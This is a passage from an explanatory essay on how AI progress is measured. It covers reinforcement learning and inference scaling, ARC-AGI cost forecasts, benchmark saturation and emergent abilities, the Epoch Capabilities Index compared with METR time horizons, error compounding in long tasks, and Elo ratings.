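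We can't infer much about cost from the comparison without knowing how much of each resource the developer was already using. A comment on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* notes that the two unnumbered axes probably cover very different absolute amounts of compute, because a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training but not on each answer. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* adds that the training axis probably counts only the compute for reasoning training. If it counted all training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from models whose pretraining was unfinished.

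The curve looks very different when plotted against total training compute instead of reinforcement learning compute. The table follows Ord's illustration, in which reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
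| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row is the same tenfold step on OpenAI's axis, which raises accuracy by about 15 points along the straight line. The first step increases total training compute by only 9%, while the last multiplies it by nearly ten. Early reinforcement learning therefore improved accuracy with little extra compute despite its shallow slope, as Ord himself says. He took a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that one developer was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

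Ord thinks scaling reinforcement learning far beyond parity would be too expensive. He estimates that a gain as large as one GPT generation would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. The estimate combines two rough conversion rates from different models and tests, so it could be off by a large factor.

Whether more training or longer reasoning is cheaper also depends on how much a developer deploys its models. In Ord's data, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives roughly the same gain as tripling the length of the model's reasoning. If reinforcement learning is already half the training bill, the tenfold increase adds 4.5 times the current training bill, while tripling the reasoning adds twice the current deployment bill. More training is still cheaper for a developer that spends over 2.25 times as much on running the model as on training it.

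The two kinds of scaling are also hard to separate in finished models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he took to be its base. He attributed the improvement at equal token counts to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer reasoning. On three tests of mathematics and science, longer reasoning accounted for 63%, 82% and 92% of the gain in points. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and suggested that it accounted for about half. They measured the effect of training alone by switching the model's reasoning off, but its answers were still about twice as long as the base model's. Ord's method handles that difference better. His exact percentages depend on fitting straight lines to scores that have a floor and a ceiling, but he reports that longer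 reasoning still accounts for much more of the gain than reinforcement learning when S-shaped curves are used.

### Reading a horizontal gap as years

In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, published results for a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of visual puzzles. According to its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% on the 100 tasks of the Semi-Private set with six attempts per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts per task and about 172 times the compute. Many people saw this as an extraordinary advance over o1, which had scored at most 32% months earlier.

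Ord objected that nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. By the estimate available in January 2025, o3's high setting cost about $3,000 a task, and he put the cost of an untrained person at $3. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut costs threefold a year and that the price of compute falls 1.4-fold a year, which together reduce costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, $3,000 would fall to $3 in about five years. Ord concluded that o3 offered a glimpse of what about $3 a task would buy in 2030. His best guess was that AI systems would pass 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

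Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 (Intelligibberish, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Performance, Retakes Benchmark Crown*, 2026). It scored 98% on the ARC-AGI-1 Semi-Private set at $0.52 a task, according to ARC Prize's verified result, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. In December 2025, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted by Willison in *GPT-5.2* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task. That was already close to what it costs to have a person do the task.

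ARC Prize has revised its cost estimate for the o3 preview twice, because OpenAI never sold the preview and the estimate has to rely on another model's prices. *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported the first revision, in spring 2025, when ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's prices and the estimate rose to about $30,000 a task. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's much lower prices, and the estimate is now $4,560. It puts the human cost at about $5. With these newer numbers Ord's calculation still gives 4.9 years, so the revisions don't explain the error.

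The cost fell from $4,560 to $0.52 in fourteen months, a factor of nearly 8,800. At a fourfold fall per year, that would have taken six and a half years. Ord's forecast of less than six years was correct as worded, because the gap closed in thirteen months, but the size of the gap on the cost axis was a very poor guide to how long closing it would take.

One reason is that the calculation assumes that progress moves the whole curve to the left at a steady pace. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small upward shift looks the same as a very large shift to the left. o3's high setting used 172 times as much compute as its low setting and scored only 12 points higher. A new model that scored 12 points higher than the low setting at the same cost would therefore seem 172 times cheaper, or 3.7 years ahead if costs fall by a factor of four each year. On the steep line for o1 on AIME, 12 points correspond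 to a factor of 2.5, or eight months. Ord's essay itself listed a higher plateau and a steeper slope as better kinds of progress than a shift to the left, and neither can be converted into a fixed number of years.

The fourfold rate was also uncertain because it came from studies of training, and Ord warned that inference might improve faster or slower. Prices also differ from compute because they include a margin set by the seller.

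The fall in cost still overstates general progress. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had trained the preview on most of the public practice tasks, and that the o3 it later released scored only 41% at its low setting. Laboratories have since tuned their systems to this kind of puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Some of the 8,800-fold fall probably reflects better preparation for ARC-AGI-1, but not all of it can, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 77% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for less than a dollar a task.

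### Why scores flatten near 100%

A model that answers 98% of questions correctly can gain at most two more points, however much better it becomes. If o1's AIME results follow the logistic curve described above, going from 80% to 95% requires multiplying compute by about 13, and going from 95% to 99% requires multiplying it by another 15. Progress seems to stall because the second step adds only 4 points, compared with 15 for the first, but the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 5% in the first step and from 5% to 1% in the second, a slightly larger proportional drop.

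Flawed questions can lower the ceiling further. Brown and colleagues found that one problem in a set of school mathematics questions had a wrong official answer. It was the only problem in their sample for which a large Llama model never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

A benchmark stops distinguishing between systems near its maximum score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for both the high and maximum reasoning settings of the model. On ARC-AGI-2, the maximum setting scores 90.4% and the high setting 88.3%. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the entries for 2 September 2026 give both GPT-6 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but 99.95% and 35% respectively on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from the software around the models, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* combines results from two set-ups.

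According to the leaderboard's notes, scores also typically level off as a model spends longer reasoning. This can happen because the model is running out of questions to get right or because longer reasoning has stopped helping. If scores level off at 40%, the second explanation is more likely, but at 97% either could be true, and only a harder test can show which.

At the low end of the curve, scores can't fall below zero, or below the rate of lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. A score that rises steadily between a floor and a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve. If each question becomes solvable at a certain amount of compute, the score is the share of questions whose threshold the model has passed. When those thresholds cluster around a middle value on a log scale and thin out evenly on both sides, the S is symmetrical in log compute.

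Earlier research found that such curves predict average scores better than scores on single tasks. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) fitted them to models spanning five orders of magnitude in training compute. When the curves were extrapolated over one more order of magnitude, the forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on a large collection of tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few underlying dimensions explained most of the differences in benchmark results among about 100 public models. Within a model family, these dimensions rose linearly with log compute, and scores on harder tasks were an S-shaped function of them. Both studies cover models from before o1, so they are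 evidence about pretraining rather than long reasoning.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Individual tasks are harder to forecast partly because some scores stay near zero as compute grows and then rise sharply. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and larger models did much better.

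Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Arithmetic tests usually count an answer only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has *T* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then *p* multiplied by itself *T* times:

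exact-match accuracy = *p*ᵀ.

In the following table the error rate per token halves from each row to the next.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 0.00000002% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| 98.75% | 94% | 78% | 28% |

The average number of wrong tokens in a 100-token answer halves with each row, from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Exact match on these answers stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. Its elasticity with respect to *p* is *T*, so a 1% improvement in per-token accuracy improves exact match by about 5% on the short answers and, with compounding, by about 170% on the long ones. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true score of 0.6% has a better than even chance of scoring zero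 on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they replaced exact match with token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens someone would have to correct, the sudden jumps became gradual improvement. With larger test sets, they also found that even the weaker models scored above zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and one that gave credit only when the model rated the correct multiple-choice option highest. Switching the multiple-choice tasks to a score based on the model's probabilities removed the jumps. The researchers also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by scoring them with similarly strict metrics.

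The formula leaves part of the sharpness unexplained. For an answer of *T* tokens, exact match equals e^(−*T* × loss), where the loss is per token. If the loss on the answer falls as a power of compute, a longer answer moves the curve to the right on a log axis without making it steeper. Brown and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to repeated sampling. For exact match to rise from 1% to 50%, the loss must fall by a factor of 6.6. At the exponent of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for general text, this takes about 220,000 times the compute. For the same rise to happen within a tenfold increase in compute, the exponent must be about 0.8. A model that jumps this sharply must therefore be improving much faster on the answer tokens than on ordinary text, and the choice of metric can't explain why.

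Errors are also often correlated. A model that has learned to carry digits will tend to get all the digits of a sum right. If a model gets each of five tokens right 90% of the time, its exact-match accuracy is 59% when errors are independent, but 90% when they always occur together.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about metrics. They agreed that exact match could hide gradual progress, but called this at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with probability-based scores partly address the classification jumps, though they did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reopened the question by plotting results against pretraining loss instead of model size. On several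 tests, their models performed no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain value and improved after that, even under continuous metrics.

Jason Wei replied differently in a 2023 blog post, arguing that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a nearly correct answer is no use. Similarly, a single mistake can make an account number or a proof worthless. On such tasks, a jump in exact match is a jump in usefulness, even if a smoother metric shows gradual improvement. Partial credit is a better measure for a draft translation, because fewer errors leave less work for an editor.

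The smoother metric is still useful for forecasting. Between the second and third rows of the table, per-token accuracy clearly improves, but the 100-token score rises only from 0.003% to 0.6%, which would look like no progress on most tests. Solving the same formula for *T* gives the length of answer a model can complete at a chosen success rate, which is the idea behind measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

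## A capability index and a time horizon for the same models

People often use two charts to summarise AI progress. One tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks into a single score per model. By Epoch's estimate, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line since April 2024, by about 15 points a year, which a September 2026 update revises to 14. The other chart, from the research organisation METR, tracks the length of task that a model can complete, which has doubled every few months. Many of the same models appear on both charts, but progress looks linear in ECI points and exponential in hours.

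### How Epoch AI builds the index

Most benchmarks stop separating the best models within one to three years, so no single test covers the whole period. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

This is a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the earlier benchmark examples. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, justifies the curve by noting that scores tend to follow an S-shape as compute grows and over time.

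A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best reproduce the known scores. Scores from the same models on two tests show which test is harder. For example, GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning has an ECI of about 142. Epoch AI lists its scores as 78% on a mock AIME contest and 19% on FrontierMath, which suggests that the mock contest's difficulty is below 142 and FrontierMath's is above it.

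The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Lewis points out that an earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ratios between gaps in scores don't depend on the choice of zero or unit, so the ECI would be an interval scale if the equation were true.

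Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is good evidence that a single score measures something real. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks with enough models in common. But rank correlations depend only on the order of the models, so we can't use them to tell whether ten points mean the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

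### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current test set contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They would take a skilled person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks METR pays such people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Researchers estimate the rest. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR then fits a separate curve for each model:

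chance of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

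With a slope of 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time. It is not how long a model can work unattended, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a mistake that made the curves too shallow. Correcting it shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so figures from before and after that date are not comparable. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. Using METR's results file with data to April 2026, the writer Dror Poleg gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

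METR has little data on long tasks. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already called the expanded test set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

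### From a straight line to an exponential

Both equations put the difference between an ability and a difficulty into a logistic curve. Epoch calls the ability *C* and reports it directly. In METR's equation the ability is log *h*, but METR reports *h*, so its chart shows the exponential of the fitted ability.

Suppose the two abilities measure the same thing in different units, so that *C* rises by a fixed number of points whenever *h* doubles. When Epoch launched the index, that number was roughly 5. The horizon of a model with capability *C* is then

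*h* = *h*₀ × 2^((*C* − *C*₀) / 5),

where *C*₀ and *h*₀ belong to some reference model. The recent trends roughly agree with this conversion. A doubling time of 129 days means 2.8 doublings a year, and dividing 14 or 15 points by 2.8 gives 5.0 to 5.3 points per doubling.

The table follows an idealised series of models that gains 15 points a year, starting from an invented horizon of 15 minutes.

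| Month | ECI | Points gained | 50% time horizon | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | | 15 minutes | |
| 4 | 135 | 5 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 140 | 5 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 145 | 5 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 16 | 150 | 5 | 4 hours | 2 hours |

Each row adds the same number of points and twice as much time as the row before. The same progress therefore looks linear in points and exponential in hours.

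The share of METR's tasks that a model completes also rises in roughly straight lines. Lewis found that this share is about six percentage points higher with each doubling of the horizon. We would expect this if the tasks were spread evenly across doublings of length, because each of the roughly 16 doublings between one second and 20 hours would then contain about 6% of the tasks. The exponential growth appears only when METR converts scores into the time humans take to do the tasks.

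Lewis suggests that human times cover such a wide range because the time a person needs may grow exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's ability. Somebody who knows the multiplication tables can answer a question from them in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can do in an afternoon. METR's own staff were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in time horizons mostly reflects how long people take, and a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain group of people.

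### Intervals that come from the curve

Lewis objects to the ECI in *General capability* (Effective Altruism Forum, August 2026) because the curve the index assumes determines the distances between models.

Under a logistic curve, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of capability, and so does moving from 88% to 95%. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%, the first move represents more than three times as much progress as the second, because it covers 23 points rather than 7. Results can in principle show which curve is better, but here the two fit almost equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared them, and according to Lewis they explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores.

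Lewis accepts that this affects the details more than the overall picture. The correlation between the ECI and a simple ranking of the models is about 0.97, so charts using either look similar. But a chart can look sensible even when its intervals mean very little. The ranking would be a terrible scale for judging speed, because a company could seem to accelerate by splitting one upgrade into a hundred small releases.

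If statisticians dropped the assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, the data would determine only the order of the models. They could also choose benchmarks with equal slopes. Each unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test, which would give a proper interval scale, much like Elo ratings in chess. Lewis replies that this scale would measure a tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, and that nobody knows how that converts into the abilities the questions are supposed to test.

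### A version update larger than all earlier progress

Time horizons seem to avoid this problem because hours have a real zero and equal spacing. But Lewis finds that treating capability as proportional to the 50% horizon gives an absurd result. Opus 4.6 would be 426 minutes ahead of Opus 4.5, which would be only 293 minutes ahead of a system that can do nothing. A routine update would have been a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

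The step from 293 to 719 minutes is modest on a logarithmic scale, at 1.3 doublings. There were between 12 and 15 doublings from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Opus 4.5, if GPT-2's horizon was between half a second and three seconds.

The size of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. When METR left out the tasks it has published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40% to 431 minutes, while most other models changed by 5 to 10%. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 stayed near 293 minutes, the step would be about half as large as all earlier progress. METR traced the difference almost entirely to a handful of machine learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's error margins are too wide to judge such steps. By Lewis's figures, the step in the 80% horizon was only 40% as large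 as all earlier progress.

Any exponential creates the same difficulty, so it also arises with other model pairs. If a quantity doubles every six months, it gains more in any seven months than in all the time before. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in minutes of time horizon, but about twice as large on the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

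Lewis's argument depends on a judgement about how big these advances really were. He considers whether that judgement could be wrong because our sense of ability is logarithmic, as hearing roughly is, which would make exponential growth feel like steady improvement. He finds this hard to accept because it would also mean that a child who goes on to a doctorate becomes many orders of magnitude better at mathematics. Intuitions on either side can't settle the point. Whether an hour at the top of the scale is worth as much as an hour at the bottom depends on what people use the models for.

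### The acceleration of 2024

Progress seems to speed up in 2024 on both scales. Epoch compared the ECI with three other measures and found the same acceleration in two of them, time horizons and a group of mathematics benchmarks. Lewis suspects the agreement comes from a shared flaw.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which these models are strongest. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. In Epoch's equation, scores can rise quickly because capability is growing fast or because the benchmark has a steep slope. Separating the two in the fit requires assuming that every benchmark has the same shape of curve.

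METR's task set also joins two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are long sequences of such actions. Small differences in reliability on single actions become large differences over a long sequence, so if a model improved at a constant rate, its score would rise slowly on the short tasks and faster on the long ones. The trend bends upwards when models complete about 25% of the tasks, which is where the long ones begin.

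An experiment by METR shows how much short tasks affect the time horizon. Its researchers edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's explanation is that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so occasional failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% later. Lewis thinks that short and long tasks need different slopes, and that a single curve has to compromise between them.

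Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes and capability may also have grown faster, and Epoch's fit may have separated the two effects correctly. Refitting the index on older benchmarks alone might help, but he did not try it because he expected the remaining data to be too sparse to show a change in trend. The date of the acceleration fits both explanations, since reasoning models and reasoning tests appeared at about the same time.

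### What Epoch, METR and other critics say

Epoch describes the ECI as linear. It says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress, but other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* itself notes a problem with the claim about impressiveness. Many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than they had been by GPT-4, although the step to GPT-5 was about twice as large on the index. The paper suggests that the many releases between the two models softened the impression, or that the data on early models are too sparse. Lewis thinks the intervals never measured impressiveness.

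METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The fit describes how horizons grow over time, but doesn't establish whether hours are the right unit of capability. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits, draws weaker conclusions about individual models than many readers of the chart do. Its author, who helped write the original paper, considers the long-run doubling rate more important than any single model's horizon. Because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, moderate errors in them barely change that rate.

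Errors in task lengths matter more for the latest models. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which stretches the top of the scale. One rough correction shortens the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the frontier models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks.

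Readers on LessWrong defended both measures. One cited a correlation of 0.85 between the ECI and METR's horizons as evidence that they reflect a common ability. Lewis agreed that this supports the ranking of the models, but said it doesn't establish how much better one is than another. Another reader recommended taking the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the trend straight. Lewis replied that a logarithmic axis makes a chart easier to read but doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

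Measuring capability may also require more than one axis. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch's data and tries four separate skills, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. Lewis would replace general claims about capability with narrower questions, and he considers economic results the least bad summary.

### From step accuracy to task length

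The disagreement over units affects investment. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests made up of short questions hide the benefits of scaling, because small gains in accuracy compound over a long task.

Their derivation treats the steps of a task like the tokens of an answer scored by exact match: each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the whole. Setting the chance of completing *H* steps equal to a required success rate *s* gives

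*p*^*H* = *s*, so *H* × ln *p* = ln *s*, and *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% multiplies the task length by about ten, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, even though the first gain is nine points and the second is less than one. When accuracy is close to 100%, *H* at 50% success is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, which is why halving the errors doubled the task length in the earlier example from Fogelson and colleagues.

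Sinha and colleagues also calculate the accuracy per step that a given horizon requires. For the 50% horizon to double repeatedly from 1 step to 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The first doubling takes a gain of 21 points and the last takes 2. Scores on a short test can therefore flatten while the horizon grows exponentially, as it does in METR's data.

The calculation correctly describes returns to accuracy, but it doesn't include compute. If errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss, as in the earlier example, each doubling of task length still takes about 90 times the compute.

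### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models last longer on a task so simple that planning and knowledge play no part. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

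The team tested four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, its accuracy therefore averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers, so the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing both.

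Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, even though the smaller models already scored close to the maximum on the first turn. This is good evidence that a short test can miss an advantage of scale. The evidence about returns to compute is weaker, because no family had more than four sizes and the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law. They also plotted the horizon against parameters rather than compute, and a horizon that rises linearly with parameters can still show diminishing returns to compute, as the outcome did for the four invented models.

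### Errors that breed errors

The experiment also contradicted the formula's assumption of a constant error rate, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so the length of the conversation caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors to the history. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns, but still made more errors after seeing errors.

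Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on the first step, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. Its 50% horizon is then about 29 steps, compared with 69 if the chance stayed at 1%. If a better model starts at 0.5% but its error rate rises at the same pace, its horizon is about 33 steps, far short of the doubling that the formula predicts.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text, and each new turn starts without the reasoning from earlier ones. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped, but asking them to check their work was not enough to solve the problem.

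The team then measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, the models' accuracies per step would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. These 2025 models would therefore score almost the same on a test of single steps, even though GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

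Real work rarely consists of identical steps. Sinha and colleagues examined another group's records of failed attempts on three more realistic tests for AI agents. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit this is subjective. METR's results also fit poorly with a constant chance of error. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Random errors at a fixed rate would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the model cannot do, which reducing careless errors would not fix.

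### When task length is the right scale

Task length is a sensible measure when a job has no value until it is finished, one mistake can spoil it, and people cannot split it into independent parts. Debugging a complicated program is an example, because each fix can reveal a new problem. Sinha and colleagues also treat task length as a possible guide to economic value, because employers pay for much human labour by the hour.

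The number of steps alone does not make a task long. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or programs could work on them at once. The running sum has the same weakness because a list of numbers can be added in parts, which the researchers acknowledge for the single-turn version. They found a similar benefit from reasoning when they replaced addition with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to divide. An ordinary program would do either job without errors.

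Task length also matters less when mistakes are easy to find and undo. The formula counts a task as failed after one error, but a programmer or an AI agent can run a test, find the error and fix it. In such work, the effort of checking may limit the use of AI more than how long it can work without an error.

Some jobs require much higher reliability than 50%, and estimates of the time horizon at those levels depend heavily on the assumed curve. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Sinha and colleagues' formula implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 implies 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to its note, measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

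Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons on these tasks also doubled every 129 days, the gap would amount to about two years of progress. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job needs. METR's author says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

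METR also warns in its note that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. The value of a longer horizon also depends on how a firm's wages are spread across tasks of different lengths. Suppose its tasks range from one minute to one working month of 167 hours, and it spends the same amount on wages in each doubling of task length. The range covers about 13 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon brings another 7.5% of the wage bill within the horizon. Returns are then linear in ECI points, at 5 points per doubling, and diminishing in hours. If the firm instead spent twice as much on each doubling of task length as on the one before, the wages within the horizon would grow roughly in proportion to its length. Returns would then be linear in hours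 and explosive in ECI points until the horizon reached the longest tasks.

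## Playing strength in board games

Board games come closer to having a natural unit of capability than time horizons, which depend on which people the researchers time, or capability indices, which depend on the curve their designers assume. People build chess programs to win, and anyone can count the wins. Chess and Go also have decades of records of how much computing power the programs used.

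### Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strength

Chess organisations rate players with a system devised by Arpad Elo. If two players have ratings *a* and *b*, the first player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. In a game without draws, this is simply the chance of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. A lead of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1.

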